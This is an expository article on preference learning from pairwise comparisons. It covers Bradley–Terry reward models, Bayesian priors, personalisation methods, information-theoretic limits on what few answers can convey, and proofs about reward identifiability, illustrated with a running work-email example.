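# How Much Intent a Few Pairwise Comparisons Can Specify

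## What a comparison records and how a system learns from it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained on a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust them toward the behaviour people want. Much of that adjustment uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Training a general assistant this way usually takes many thousands of choices from many people. Newer work on personalisation tries to fit a system to one person using that person's own choices, which may number only five or fifty. Researchers don't yet know how much so few choices can determine, and how much of the resulting behaviour was already in the model.

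Suppose a person asks an assistant for five work emails over a week, including one to decline a meeting and one to chase a late invoice. For each email, the assistant offers two drafts, and the person always picks the shorter, blunter one. The person may like short emails, or they may not care about length but dislike apology and padding, which make emails longer. Perhaps they want bluntness only with suppliers, or were in a hurry that week. The five choices fit all of these explanations. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes this as a problem of attribution, in which a choice is an uncertain observation of what the person really prefers.

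A comparison records which of two responses a person judged better, but not whether either was good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen response only has to beat the alternative on the screen. Both drafts of the invoice email may have been too long for the person's taste. Some interfaces let the person rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. A forced choice also hides indifference. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators could answer "neutral", and they did so in 31% of their judgements about helpfulness and 44% of those about harmlessness.

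### From choices to numbers

Most methods assume that behind a person's choices lies a reward function, a rule that gives every possible response a number, higher for what the person wants more. The Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to choices. For a request *x* and a reward function *r*, the probability that the person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

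If the blunt draft has a reward of 3 and the polite one a reward of 1, the difference is 2 and the probability of picking the blunt draft is about 0.88. The model therefore allows for slips, since a person who really prefers the blunt draft by this much would still pick the polite one about one time in eight. With equal rewards, the probability of picking either draft is 0.5.

Nobody can observe the reward function directly, so developers estimate it with a reward model, a network they train to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network often starts as a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the leanings of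 the language model they started from.

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every score does not change the predicted choices, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* In the setting of Rafailov and colleagues, the constant may differ from one request to the next. The formula also makes an assumption about people that can fail. For example, no reward function fits someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training still returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed choice frequencies on the pairs that people compared.

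### Three things "intent" can cover

"Intent" can refer to which of two texts is better, how much better it is, or what the person would want in cases they haven't been shown. A comparison records only which text is better.

People can reliably choose one response over another without strongly preferring it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a pair of responses that differ only by an obvious spelling error with a pair in which one gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People would pick the better response nearly every time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same size. Whitfill and Slocum then asked labellers how much they would pay to move from the worse response to the better one, on more than 25,000 pairs. A model that learned from these amounts predicted new ones with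 56% less squared error than a model that learned from binary choices. Part of that gap is expected, because the first model trained on the quantity the test measured, but the second should have come much closer if it had recovered strength of preference from the choices alone.

Comparisons also leave unseen cases open. The person with the five emails made choices about invoices and meetings, which don't show whether they would want a blunt letter of condolence. A system that writes the letter has to rely on something else to decide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates several targets that an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. A comparison is evidence of a revealed preference, and the other targets have to be inferred. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)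 argues similarly, on the basis that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. On that view, choosing a blunt draft is a clue to what the person cares about, and it is a mistake to treat bluntness as the goal itself.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For a reward function *r* and a person's choices *D*,

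$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r)\,P(D \mid r)$$

The prior, *P(r)*, is the probability the system assigns to the reward function *r* describing the person's wishes before it has any of their comparisons. The likelihood, *P(D | r)*, is the probability of the person's choices, *D*, if *r* were their true reward function, and the Bradley–Terry formula supplies it. The posterior is the probability the system assigns to *r* after taking those choices into account.

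We can apply the rule to the email example by comparing three explanations: the person cares only about brevity, only about bluntness, or about neither. In the first two cases, we assume the favoured draft has a reward 2 higher than its rival, so each choice has probability 0.88 and all five together have probability 0.53. An indifferent person would make the same five choices one time in 32. The priors below are illustrative.

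| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the five choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short emails | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Wants blunt emails | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Indifferent | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The five choices nearly rule out indifference, but they don't help distinguish brevity from bluntness, and the odds stay at three to one in favour of brevity. With the same evidence, a system with the opposite prior would end up at three to one in favour of bluntness. More pairs of the same kind would not help, but one pair that set a short, gracious draft against a long, blunt one would. If the person chose the short draft, the odds for brevity would rise to about 22 to one.

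Some methods carry out this calculation explicitly. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers a posterior over how much weight a user gives to each of several rewards, then uses the posterior mean to blend models that each specialise in one reward. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users were drawn from the prior the method assumed, so the result confirms the arithmetic but not that the prior suits real people.

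### The same rule in fine-tuning

A reward model only scores text. To get an assistant that writes high-scoring text, developers fine-tune a language model to earn more reward, and they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *π* is the tuned model and *π₀* the base model, each of which gives a probability to every response *y*. In practice *π₀* has often had a round of training on example answers already. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy would be to produce the single highest-scoring text every time. With it, the best tuned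 model has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof. Written in terms of *π\**, the objective is a constant minus *β* times the divergence between *π* and *π\**. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so *π\** maximizes the objective.

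This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponential of the scaled reward as the likelihood, and the tuned model as the posterior. Suppose the base model can write only two drafts, a polite one with probability 0.9 and a blunt one with probability 0.1, and the blunt draft's reward is higher by 2. With *β* = 1, the tuned model writes the blunt draft 45% of the time. Halving *β* raises that to 86%, and doubling it lowers it to 23%. If the base model gives a response zero probability, the tuned model does too, whatever the reward.

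The prior here is over texts, whereas the one in the table was over the person's wishes. A system that learns from comparisons may have both, and pretraining can shape both, because it influences how the reward model interprets the choices and it supplies the probabilities that the reward then adjusts. The formula describes an ideal end point. Korbak and colleagues note that a network of the given design may be unable to represent the exact posterior, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

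### Three ways to use a person's choices

Developers can use comparisons to train a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. They may train a reward model first and then fine-tune against it, as above, or skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for *π\** to express the reward through the tuned model's own probabilities. The term *Z(x)* is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels, leaving a training rule that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Such training needs a lot of data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a reward model usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, far more than one person will supply.

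A cheaper method fits a small per-user term. The system learns most of the reward function from many people and estimates only a few numbers for each newcomer. Shenfeld and colleagues write a person's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions (a low-rank reward model, in the jargon) and estimate the weights from about 10 to 20 answers. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the reward for user *u* into a shared reward and a personal deviation:

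$$r_u(x,y) = r_{\text{shared}}(x,y) + d_u(x,y)$$

Both methods penalise large personal terms, and the penalty acts as a prior. In Eldagla and colleagues' version, a person who has answered nothing gets a deviation of zero and so inherits the shared reward.

The third method leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the choices in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), for example, the prompt lists pairs of screen designs a user has already compared and the user's picks, then presents a new pair and asks the model which design this user would prefer. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a model across many synthetic users to get better at reading such lists. They describe *N* binary choices as an *N*-bit representation of the user, so the choices can convey at most *N* bits. How the model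 interprets the list depends entirely on its earlier training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) expects practical systems to combine methods, using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable, long-term preferences.

### Two controls

Suppose the assistant has the five email choices and correctly predicts that the person will take the short, blunt draft in a sixth pair. The five choices may not have affected the prediction, since the model might have predicted the same for anybody.

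Researchers use two controls to measure how much a person's own comparisons improve a system's predictions. In the no-comparisons control, the system predicts the same new choices without seeing any of the person's earlier ones, so its accuracy comes from the prior. In the other-user control, it sees someone else's comparisons instead. These still show the system what the task is and what people generally like, so the person's own contribution is the accuracy their comparisons add beyond this control. For fitted reward functions, Eldagla and colleagues score a person's held-out choices with a "global" reward from the whole population, another user's reward and the person's own reward. They subtract the other user's result from the person's own to get the gain from personalisation.

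He and colleagues ran both controls on real annotators, with one to eight earlier judgements in the prompt. In some conditions, the prompt also included the annotator's spoken reasons or a log of their clicks. On helpfulness, where guessing among three answers would score 33%, the models scored 49.6% with no examples and 51.0% with the annotator's own, a gain of 1.4 points. On the subset of items that allowed a comparison with another annotator's examples, the models scored 51.5% with the annotator's own and 47.1% with the other's, a gain of 4.4 points. The other annotators' examples seem to have been worse than none, which makes the annotator's own look more valuable in the second comparison.

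*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured benefit of a user's history can depend on the choice of control. The system in the study sorted news articles into categories using a user's past articles. These are a different kind of history from comparisons, but the same tests apply. With the user's own history, the system was right 79.4% of the time, which was 10.1 points better than with a random other user's history, 4.8 points better than with the history hidden, and only 2.3 points better than a system trained without histories from the start. Hiding the history handicaps a system that has learned to rely on it, and swapping in a random user's history changes the subject matter as well as the person. When the researchers instead built substitute histories from other users' articles, matched for category and similar in wording, the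 10.1-point difference shrank to 0.9.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) therefore uses a graded series of substitutes, from single records that match the original's content, to records from random users, to another user's whole profile. In the email example, the closest match would be another person's choices between the same ten drafts. If that person also chose the short, blunt draft every time, the two sets of evidence would be identical, and the other-user control would show no effect specific to the first person.

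## Counting arguments: how much a few answers can carry

The two controls measure how much a person's comparisons added in a particular trial. A counting argument sets an upper limit on how much they could add in any trial, whatever the system or questions. This limit depends only on the number of answers and how often the person answers by mistake.

### The limit for perfect answers

Suppose a system asks a person *k* questions, each with two possible answers, and has no other information about the person. Each question doubles the number of possible records of the session, so there are 2^*k* possible records after *k* questions, even if the system chooses each question based on earlier answers. If people could want more than 2^*k* different things, at least two people with different wishes would leave the same record, and the system would have to treat them alike.

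Five answers can separate at most 32 alternatives, twenty at most 1,048,576, and fifty at most about 10^15. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so *k* answers carry at most *k* bits. They carry that much only if each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. An answer the system could have predicted adds almost no information.

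The system wrote both drafts in a comparison, so even if they run to thousands of words, it learns only which one the person picked. That choice carries at most one bit. A richer answer can carry more, such as up to three bits for a rating on an eight-point scale.

The same count limits how often a system can be right. Each of the 2^*k* records leads the system to one final guess about the person. If the best single guess for everybody would be right with probability *q*, then each of these guesses contributes at most *q* to the total, so

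$$P(\text{right after } k \text{ answers}) \le 2^k q$$

With perfect answers, each question can at most double the chance of being right. Slips only make things worse.

### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the person gives the answer that matches their real preference with probability *p*, and slips independently each time. To see how much such an answer is worth, we need a measure of how unpredictable the slips are. An outcome with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, which is one bit for a coin toss and three bits for something that happens one time in eight. Averaging over the two outcomes, a true answer and a slip, gives the binary entropy:

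$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 90% reliability, a correct answer carries 0.15 bits and a wrong one carries 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

An answer has two possible values, so it holds at most one bit. Even someone who knew the person's real preference would have *H(p)* bits of uncertainty about the answer, because the person might slip. Those bits carry no information about the preference, so each answer gives the system at most 1 − *H(p)* bits about it.

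Counting gives the same result. In a long series of *k* answers, about 2^(*kH(p)*) patterns of slips are likely. To recognise an alternative despite the slips, the system has to reserve that many possible records of answers for it. There are only 2^*k* possible records, so the system can distinguish at most about 2^(*k*(1 − *H(p)*)) alternatives. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers doesn't raise this limit, since each answer still adds at most 1 − *H(p)* bits.

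| Reliability | Bits per answer | 5 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 26.6 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Twenty answers can separate about 1,600 alternatives at 90% reliability, but only about five at 70%. Real choices may also convey much less information than their reliability allows. In the email example, five choices at 88% reliability could have carried up to 2.4 bits. But they gave information only about whether the person was indifferent, which had a prior of 0.2, so they could reveal at most *H*(0.2) = 0.72 bits.

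The last row of the table matters because the Bradley–Terry model predicts low reliability whenever two responses are close in reward. Near 50%, an answer carries about 2.9 × (*p* − ½)² bits, so halving the distance from 50% quarters the information. Low reliability also means a question must be repeated many more times. At 70% reliability, the majority of nine independent answers is right 90% of the time, but at 55%, reaching 90% takes about 160 answers.

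The Bradley–Terry model ties all the choice probabilities to one set of rewards, but assuming it reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank items by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no pair's outcome is close to certain. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*. Their method, which does not assume the model, counts how often each item beats a random rival. In simulations with ten items, two methods built for more structured choices often failed once the researchers replaced some of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random ones.

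### Ranking items that lie in a few dimensions

Assuming that the items are related reduces the number of comparisons even more. Without that assumption, 100 drafts have 100! possible orders, and singling out one takes about 525 bits. Sorting methods need close to that many comparisons. However, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that they need each answer before they can choose the next question, and that the answers must be reliable and free of cycles.

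Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how much a low-dimensional structure reduces the number of comparisons needed. They place *n* items at known points in a *d*-dimensional space, where each dimension might be a feature such as length or bluntness. The person's ideal item is an unknown point in the same space, and they prefer whichever item is closer to it. Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test, where an optician can find a good lens among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, because the optician understands how the lenses relate to each other.

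Each comparison then corresponds to a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that crosses the segment between the two items at its midpoint and at right angles. People prefer the item on their side of this boundary, so an answer places the person in one of two half-spaces. The boundaries for all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs cut the space into cells. Two people rank the items in the same order exactly when they are in the same cell, so the number of cells is the number of possible rankings.

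With three drafts on a single scale of length, only four of the six orders are possible. Someone whose ideal length is short ranks them short, medium, long, and someone with a longer ideal may put the medium or long draft first, but nobody puts the medium draft last. For the general case, let *Q(n, d)* be the number of cells. Jamieson and Nowak use a recursion from earlier work on preference scaling:

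$$Q(n,d) = Q(n-1,d) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1)$$

with *Q*(1, *d*) = 1 and *Q*(*n*, 0) = 1. Adding the *n*th item adds *n* − 1 boundaries, one for its comparison with each earlier item. The existing boundaries cut each new one into *Q*(*n* − 1, *d* − 1) pieces, and each piece splits an old cell in two. Four items in two dimensions, for example, have 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 possible rankings out of 24.

For large *n*, the recursion gives approximately

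$$Q(n,d) \approx \frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\,d!}$$

Since each answer carries at most one bit, any method that can find every possible ranking needs at least log₂ *Q(n, d)* answers. For 100 items in two dimensions, this is log₂(100⁴/8) = log₂(12,500,000), or about 24 answers. For 1,000 items in ten dimensions, it is about 168. The table also gives the minimum number of answers a system needs to find the exact ranking nearly every time when answers are unreliable, based on how much information each can carry.

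| Items | Dimensions | Bits | Answers at 90% reliability | Answers at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12.3 | at least 23 | at least 103 |
| 100 | 2 | 23.6 | at least 44 | at least 199 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 167.5 | at least 315 | at least 1,411 |
| 100 | no structure | 524.8 | at least 988 | at least 4,420 |

With perfect answers, fifty comparisons could be enough to order 100 items in one or two dimensions. At 70% reliability, fifty are too few for any row of the table. The structure doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed when there are many features and few items, because all *n*! orders are possible if *n* is at most *d* + 1.

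### Adaptive and random questions

Jamieson and Nowak also give a method that comes close to the bound on average. It takes the items in random order and inserts them one at a time into the ranking so far. It asks the person about a pair only when the earlier answers don't already determine the response, which is when the boundary for that pair crosses the cell where the person must be. If the boundary misses the cell, everyone in the cell would answer the same way, so the method fills in the answer itself.

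Such questions soon become rare. Once *k* items are in place, the probability that earlier answers don't settle a given comparison with the next item is at most about 2*da*/*k*², where *a* is a constant. There are *k* such comparisons, so the expected number of questions for that item is at most about 2*da*/*k*. Summed over all items, the total is on the order of *d* log *n*, as long as no ranking is much more likely than the others. In simulations with 100 random items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the method never asked more than twice as many questions as the lower bound.

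Random questions do far worse. At least *d* boundaries enclose each cell, and a set of questions that misses any of them leaves the ranking open. If *m* of the *N* possible pairs are chosen at random, the probability of pinning down the ranking is therefore at most

$$\binom{m}{d}\bigg/\binom{N}{d}$$

One hundred items in two dimensions form 4,950 pairs. Fifty random comparisons succeed at most one time in 10,000, and an even chance of success requires about 3,500 comparisons. With 1,000 items in ten dimensions, an even chance requires comparing about 466,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

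An exact ranking is a harsh test, because a single undecided pair counts as failure. But questions fixed in advance also waste answers when the aim is only to locate the person. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, use the same picture of an ideal point and count the cells that *k* fixed comparisons can produce in *d* dimensions. There are at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{k}{i}$$

which for twenty comparisons in two dimensions is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, or 7.7 bits instead of 20. Most of the million conceivable records can't occur, because some answers follow from others. Massimino and Davenport prove that the number of fixed comparisons has to grow in proportion to *d* divided by the permitted error. Suppose people's ideal points lie in a ten-dimensional ball. With 73 or fewer fixed comparisons, there will always be two people who give identical answers but whose ideals are a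 tenth of the ball's radius apart. They found that adapting the questions to earlier answers cuts the number substantially.

Even in two dimensions, adaptive questioning can require almost as many comparisons as there are items if the items are arranged badly. Jamieson and Nowak show that 100 items placed along a parabola can leave the person in a cell with 99 sides, so confirming the ranking takes 99 comparisons.

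Jamieson and Nowak also analyze mistaken answers. If mistakes are independent, the method can ask each open question several times and take the majority answer. For 100 items and answers that are right 70% of the time, their guarantee of finding the exact ranking nine times in ten requires 119 votes on every open question. But a single person may make the same mistake each time, and then asking again doesn't help. Jamieson and Nowak handle this by asking about other items that probably lie between the two being compared. If the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A over B.

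This method was tested on people's judgements of how similar 100 sonar recordings sounded. In two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the comparisons, or roughly 700 for each ranking, and disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. A two-dimensional map built from all the similarity data still disagreed on 23%, so most of the error came from mistakes in the judgements or from representing them in only two dimensions. Even this adaptive method needed far more comparisons than a person who will answer at most fifty questions would provide.

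### Finding a direction to within 30 degrees

An assistant rarely needs a full ranking. It may be enough to know roughly how much a person cares about each of several features. Suppose their reward is a weighted sum of ten features. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which response they prefer, so their preferences depend only on the direction of the weight vector in ten-dimensional space. If the feature differences in new pairs point in random directions, an estimate within 30 degrees of the true direction will be wrong on at most 30/180, or one sixth, of those pairs. It will therefore predict at least 83% of the person's error-free choices.

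Assume that before any answers all directions are equally likely. A guess is close enough if the true direction lies in a cap around it on the ten-dimensional sphere. The share of the sphere that the cap covers is

$$q = \frac{\int_0^{\pi/6}\sin^8\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^8\theta\,d\theta} \approx \frac{0.0002435}{0.8590} \approx \frac{1}{3528}$$

where the exponent is the number of dimensions minus two. A blind guess therefore succeeds one time in 3,528. By the doubling rule, five perfect answers raise this to at most 32 in 3,528, or 0.9%. Success nine times in ten takes at least twelve perfect answers, since eleven allow at most 2,048 in 3,528.

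For unreliable answers, we can compare the success rate we want, *s*, with the rate for a blind guess, *q*. Turning answers into a guess can't create information, so the answers must carry at least

$$s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

bits. With *s* = 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × log₂(3,175) = 10.47 and the second is −0.33, so the total is about 10.1 bits. At 70% reliability each answer carries at most 0.1187 bits, and 10.14/0.1187 = 85.4, so the system needs at least 86 answers. At 90% reliability it needs at least 20. The same formula shows that fifty answers at 70% reliability could get within 30 degrees at most 59% of the time, and twenty at most 27%. These are lower bounds on the number of answers, and a practical method may need many more.

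This calculation averages over people, whereas *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) proves a limit for the worst case with perfect answers. Each comparison splits the set of directions that fit the earlier answers, and some person's answers always leave the larger part, so at least 2^(−*t*) of the sphere remains after *t* answers. So in *d* dimensions, any method will be unable to distinguish some pair of directions more than 2^(−(*t*+1)/(*d*−1)) radians apart. In ten dimensions, this angle is 36 degrees after five answers, 11 after twenty and about 1 after fifty. In a hundred dimensions, it is still 40 degrees after fifty.

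Scheinberg and Xiong's own method nearly matches this limit, using on the order of *d* log(*d*/*ε*) comparisons for an error of *ε*. However, it can place its test points anywhere in the space, while an assistant can only offer drafts it can write. The dimension has a large effect on the number of comparisons needed, which is also why methods with a small per-user term are designed to describe people with few numbers, since each extra number requires more answers.

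### The alignment dimension

The counts so far are for learning what the person wants, but a system that only has to produce an acceptable response may need much less information. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a system can learn to do this from finite data. In this setting, a response is either acceptable or not. A base model writes several candidates for each request, and each candidate has at least some fixed chance of being acceptable. The system receives some requests with every candidate marked as accepted or rejected, then has to pick an acceptable candidate for a new request.

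The system starts with a set of reward functions it considers possible, one of which is the true one. Suppose there is a list of *D* pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same request, such that for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in the set accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. Knowing the winners of some pairs then doesn't determine the winner of any other pair, and there are 2^*D* combinations to tell apart. The alignment dimension is the largest *D* for which such a list exists. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the system can learn to pick acceptable responses, with any desired reliability, if and only if this number is finite.

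In the email example, suppose the system assumes that a person accepts either only blunt drafts or only polite ones, whatever the email is about. The alignment dimension is then 1, and a single clear choice settles every future email. If the person's taste could instead vary independently across 100 kinds of email, the dimension would be 100, and choices about five kinds would leave the other 95 open. The same answers settle more in the first case because the system assumed fewer possible tastes beforehand.

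The number of possible reward functions is a poor guide to how much data the system needs. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with infinitely many requests and two possible responses to each. The first response is always acceptable, and the second may or may not be, independently for each request. No finite number of answers could identify the reward function, but the system can behave well without any. It can pick the first response whenever that is a candidate, and if the second is the only candidate, it must be acceptable as long as at least one candidate is. The alignment dimension is therefore zero. A system that first fitted a reward function to past data and then maximised it could do worse, since the fitted function might wrongly rate an unseen second response as acceptable and lead the system to choose it.

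The theorem is mainly about whether learning is possible, and its guarantees need more data than one person would give. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labelled requests grows as

$$\frac{c^2}{\varepsilon}\left(D + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where *c* is the number of candidates per request, *ε* the permitted failure rate and *δ* the chance that training goes wrong. If half of the base model's responses are acceptable and the system may fail on 10% of requests, the result calls for six candidates, and the factor in front is already 360. The labels are also richer than comparisons, because they mark every response as acceptable or not. Hanneke and colleagues leave the case of real-valued rewards and pairwise preferences open.

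### Few bits and detailed behaviour

A small number of bits can still have a large effect on behaviour. If a system can already write letters in two styles, one answer can switch it from one to the other and change every sentence it writes. The answer supplies one bit, and the system already had the rest, including the vocabulary, the tone and what to leave out. We therefore can't tell how detailed the resulting behaviour will be by counting bits.

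We also can't tell from it how good that behaviour will be. The figure of 86 answers for the direction example depends on the assumption that all directions are equally likely. If nine people in ten had tastes within 30 degrees of one common direction, a system that started from that direction would succeed 90% of the time with no answers. Someone whose tastes pointed the opposite way would get a poor result from the same starting guess, and the system might never detect the error from only five or ten unreliable answers.

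## Proofs of what comparisons leave undetermined

In the email example, the five choices left open whether the person wanted short emails or blunt ones. That ambiguity comes from a lack of data, and one well-chosen pair of drafts could help resolve it. Other ambiguities, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward, remain however many comparisons the person makes.

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it, up to differences that don't matter. Proofs about identifiability usually assume unlimited comparisons. If unlimited comparisons can't settle a question, five or fifty can't either, and a system that behaves in a definite way on that question must be relying on its prior.

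### Reward functions that predict the same choices

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general method for finding what a source of data leaves undetermined about a reward function. They treat the source as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data the source would produce under it. Two reward functions belong to the same group if *f* returns the same data for both. Learning from that source can at best identify the group that contains the true reward function. They describe each group by listing the transformations that change a reward function without changing the data.

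Skalse and colleagues study tasks with several steps. In each step, an agent takes an action *a* that moves it from a state *s* to a state *s′* and earns a reward. A person compares sequences of steps by their total reward, with each step's reward counting for a little less than the last, by a discount factor *γ*. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the person compares complete sequences, from the start of the task, and makes errors as in the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward function except for two transformations.

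One is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(*s*), the same for every starting state, and changes the rewards to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, suppose an assistant earns a reward of 3 for writing an outline and then 10 for turning it into an email. With a discount of 0.9, the total is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. If Φ is 10 for having an outline and 0 otherwise, the outline's reward rises by 9 to 12 and the email's falls by 10 to 0, so the total is still 12. Comparisons of finished work therefore can't show whether the person values the outline for its own sake. Comparisons of single steps could show this, and Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible partial sequences rule out potential shaping.

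The other transformation is a mask, which changes the rewards of steps that can never happen. If the assistant cannot send emails, no comparison of its work includes an email sent without permission. The person would make the same choices whether the reward for sending one were −50 or +5.

If the person never makes mistakes, comparisons also can't reveal the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the order of the sequences unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, doubling a reward difference of 2 raises the probability of choosing the better option from 0.88 to 0.98, which enough repeated choices would reveal.

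### When the ambiguity does no harm

A system doesn't need to know which reward function in a group is the true one if all of them recommend the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce, and let *g*(*R*) be what the system needs from *R*, such as the best way to act. The ambiguity is harmless if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

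The outline example meets this condition. If writing the email directly has a reward of 10, using an outline is better, 12 to 10, both before and after the shaping. The person has left the value of an outline undetermined, but the assistant doesn't need to know it. More generally, Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study, including noisy comparisons, carry enough information to compute the best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance.

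This is a good reply to the worry that infinitely many reward functions fit any set of choices, but it assumes that the system will act in the environment the comparisons came from. Suppose developers later let the assistant send emails. The rewards of −50 and +5 for sending without permission were in the same group, and the difference between them had no effect before. Now the assistant should ask first if the reward is −50, but if it is +5, the best action may be to send without asking. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that learn from a person's behaviour instead of their comparisons. They show that a reward function can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still give arbitrary values to every action whose consequences are different in the next.

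### Three cases where the best policy stays hidden

In the usual model of such comparisons, people judge short clips of behaviour by the total reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that in three cases even unlimited choices of this kind can fail to reveal the best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in each state.

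Comparisons can leave the best action undetermined even when people make no mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning and losing, where losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning has a reward of 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should take the safe option. In both cases, the person prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so comparisons between these outcomes can't determine which action the agent should take.

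When a task can vary in length, comparisons between clips of equal length can leave the best policy undetermined, even if people sometimes choose by mistake. Suppose each step toward a goal has a reward of −1, so the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to the reward of every step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices don't change. But each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep moving forever. Comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the two reward functions, and the theorems of Skalse and colleagues allow such comparisons.

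One-step clips leave the discount undetermined. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, for a reward of 5, or ask a clarifying question, for a reward of 0 now and 6 on the next turn. Asking is better only if the discount is above 5/6, but comparisons of single turns give the same result for any discount. Knox and colleagues note that prominent projects training language models on human preferences have used one-step clips.

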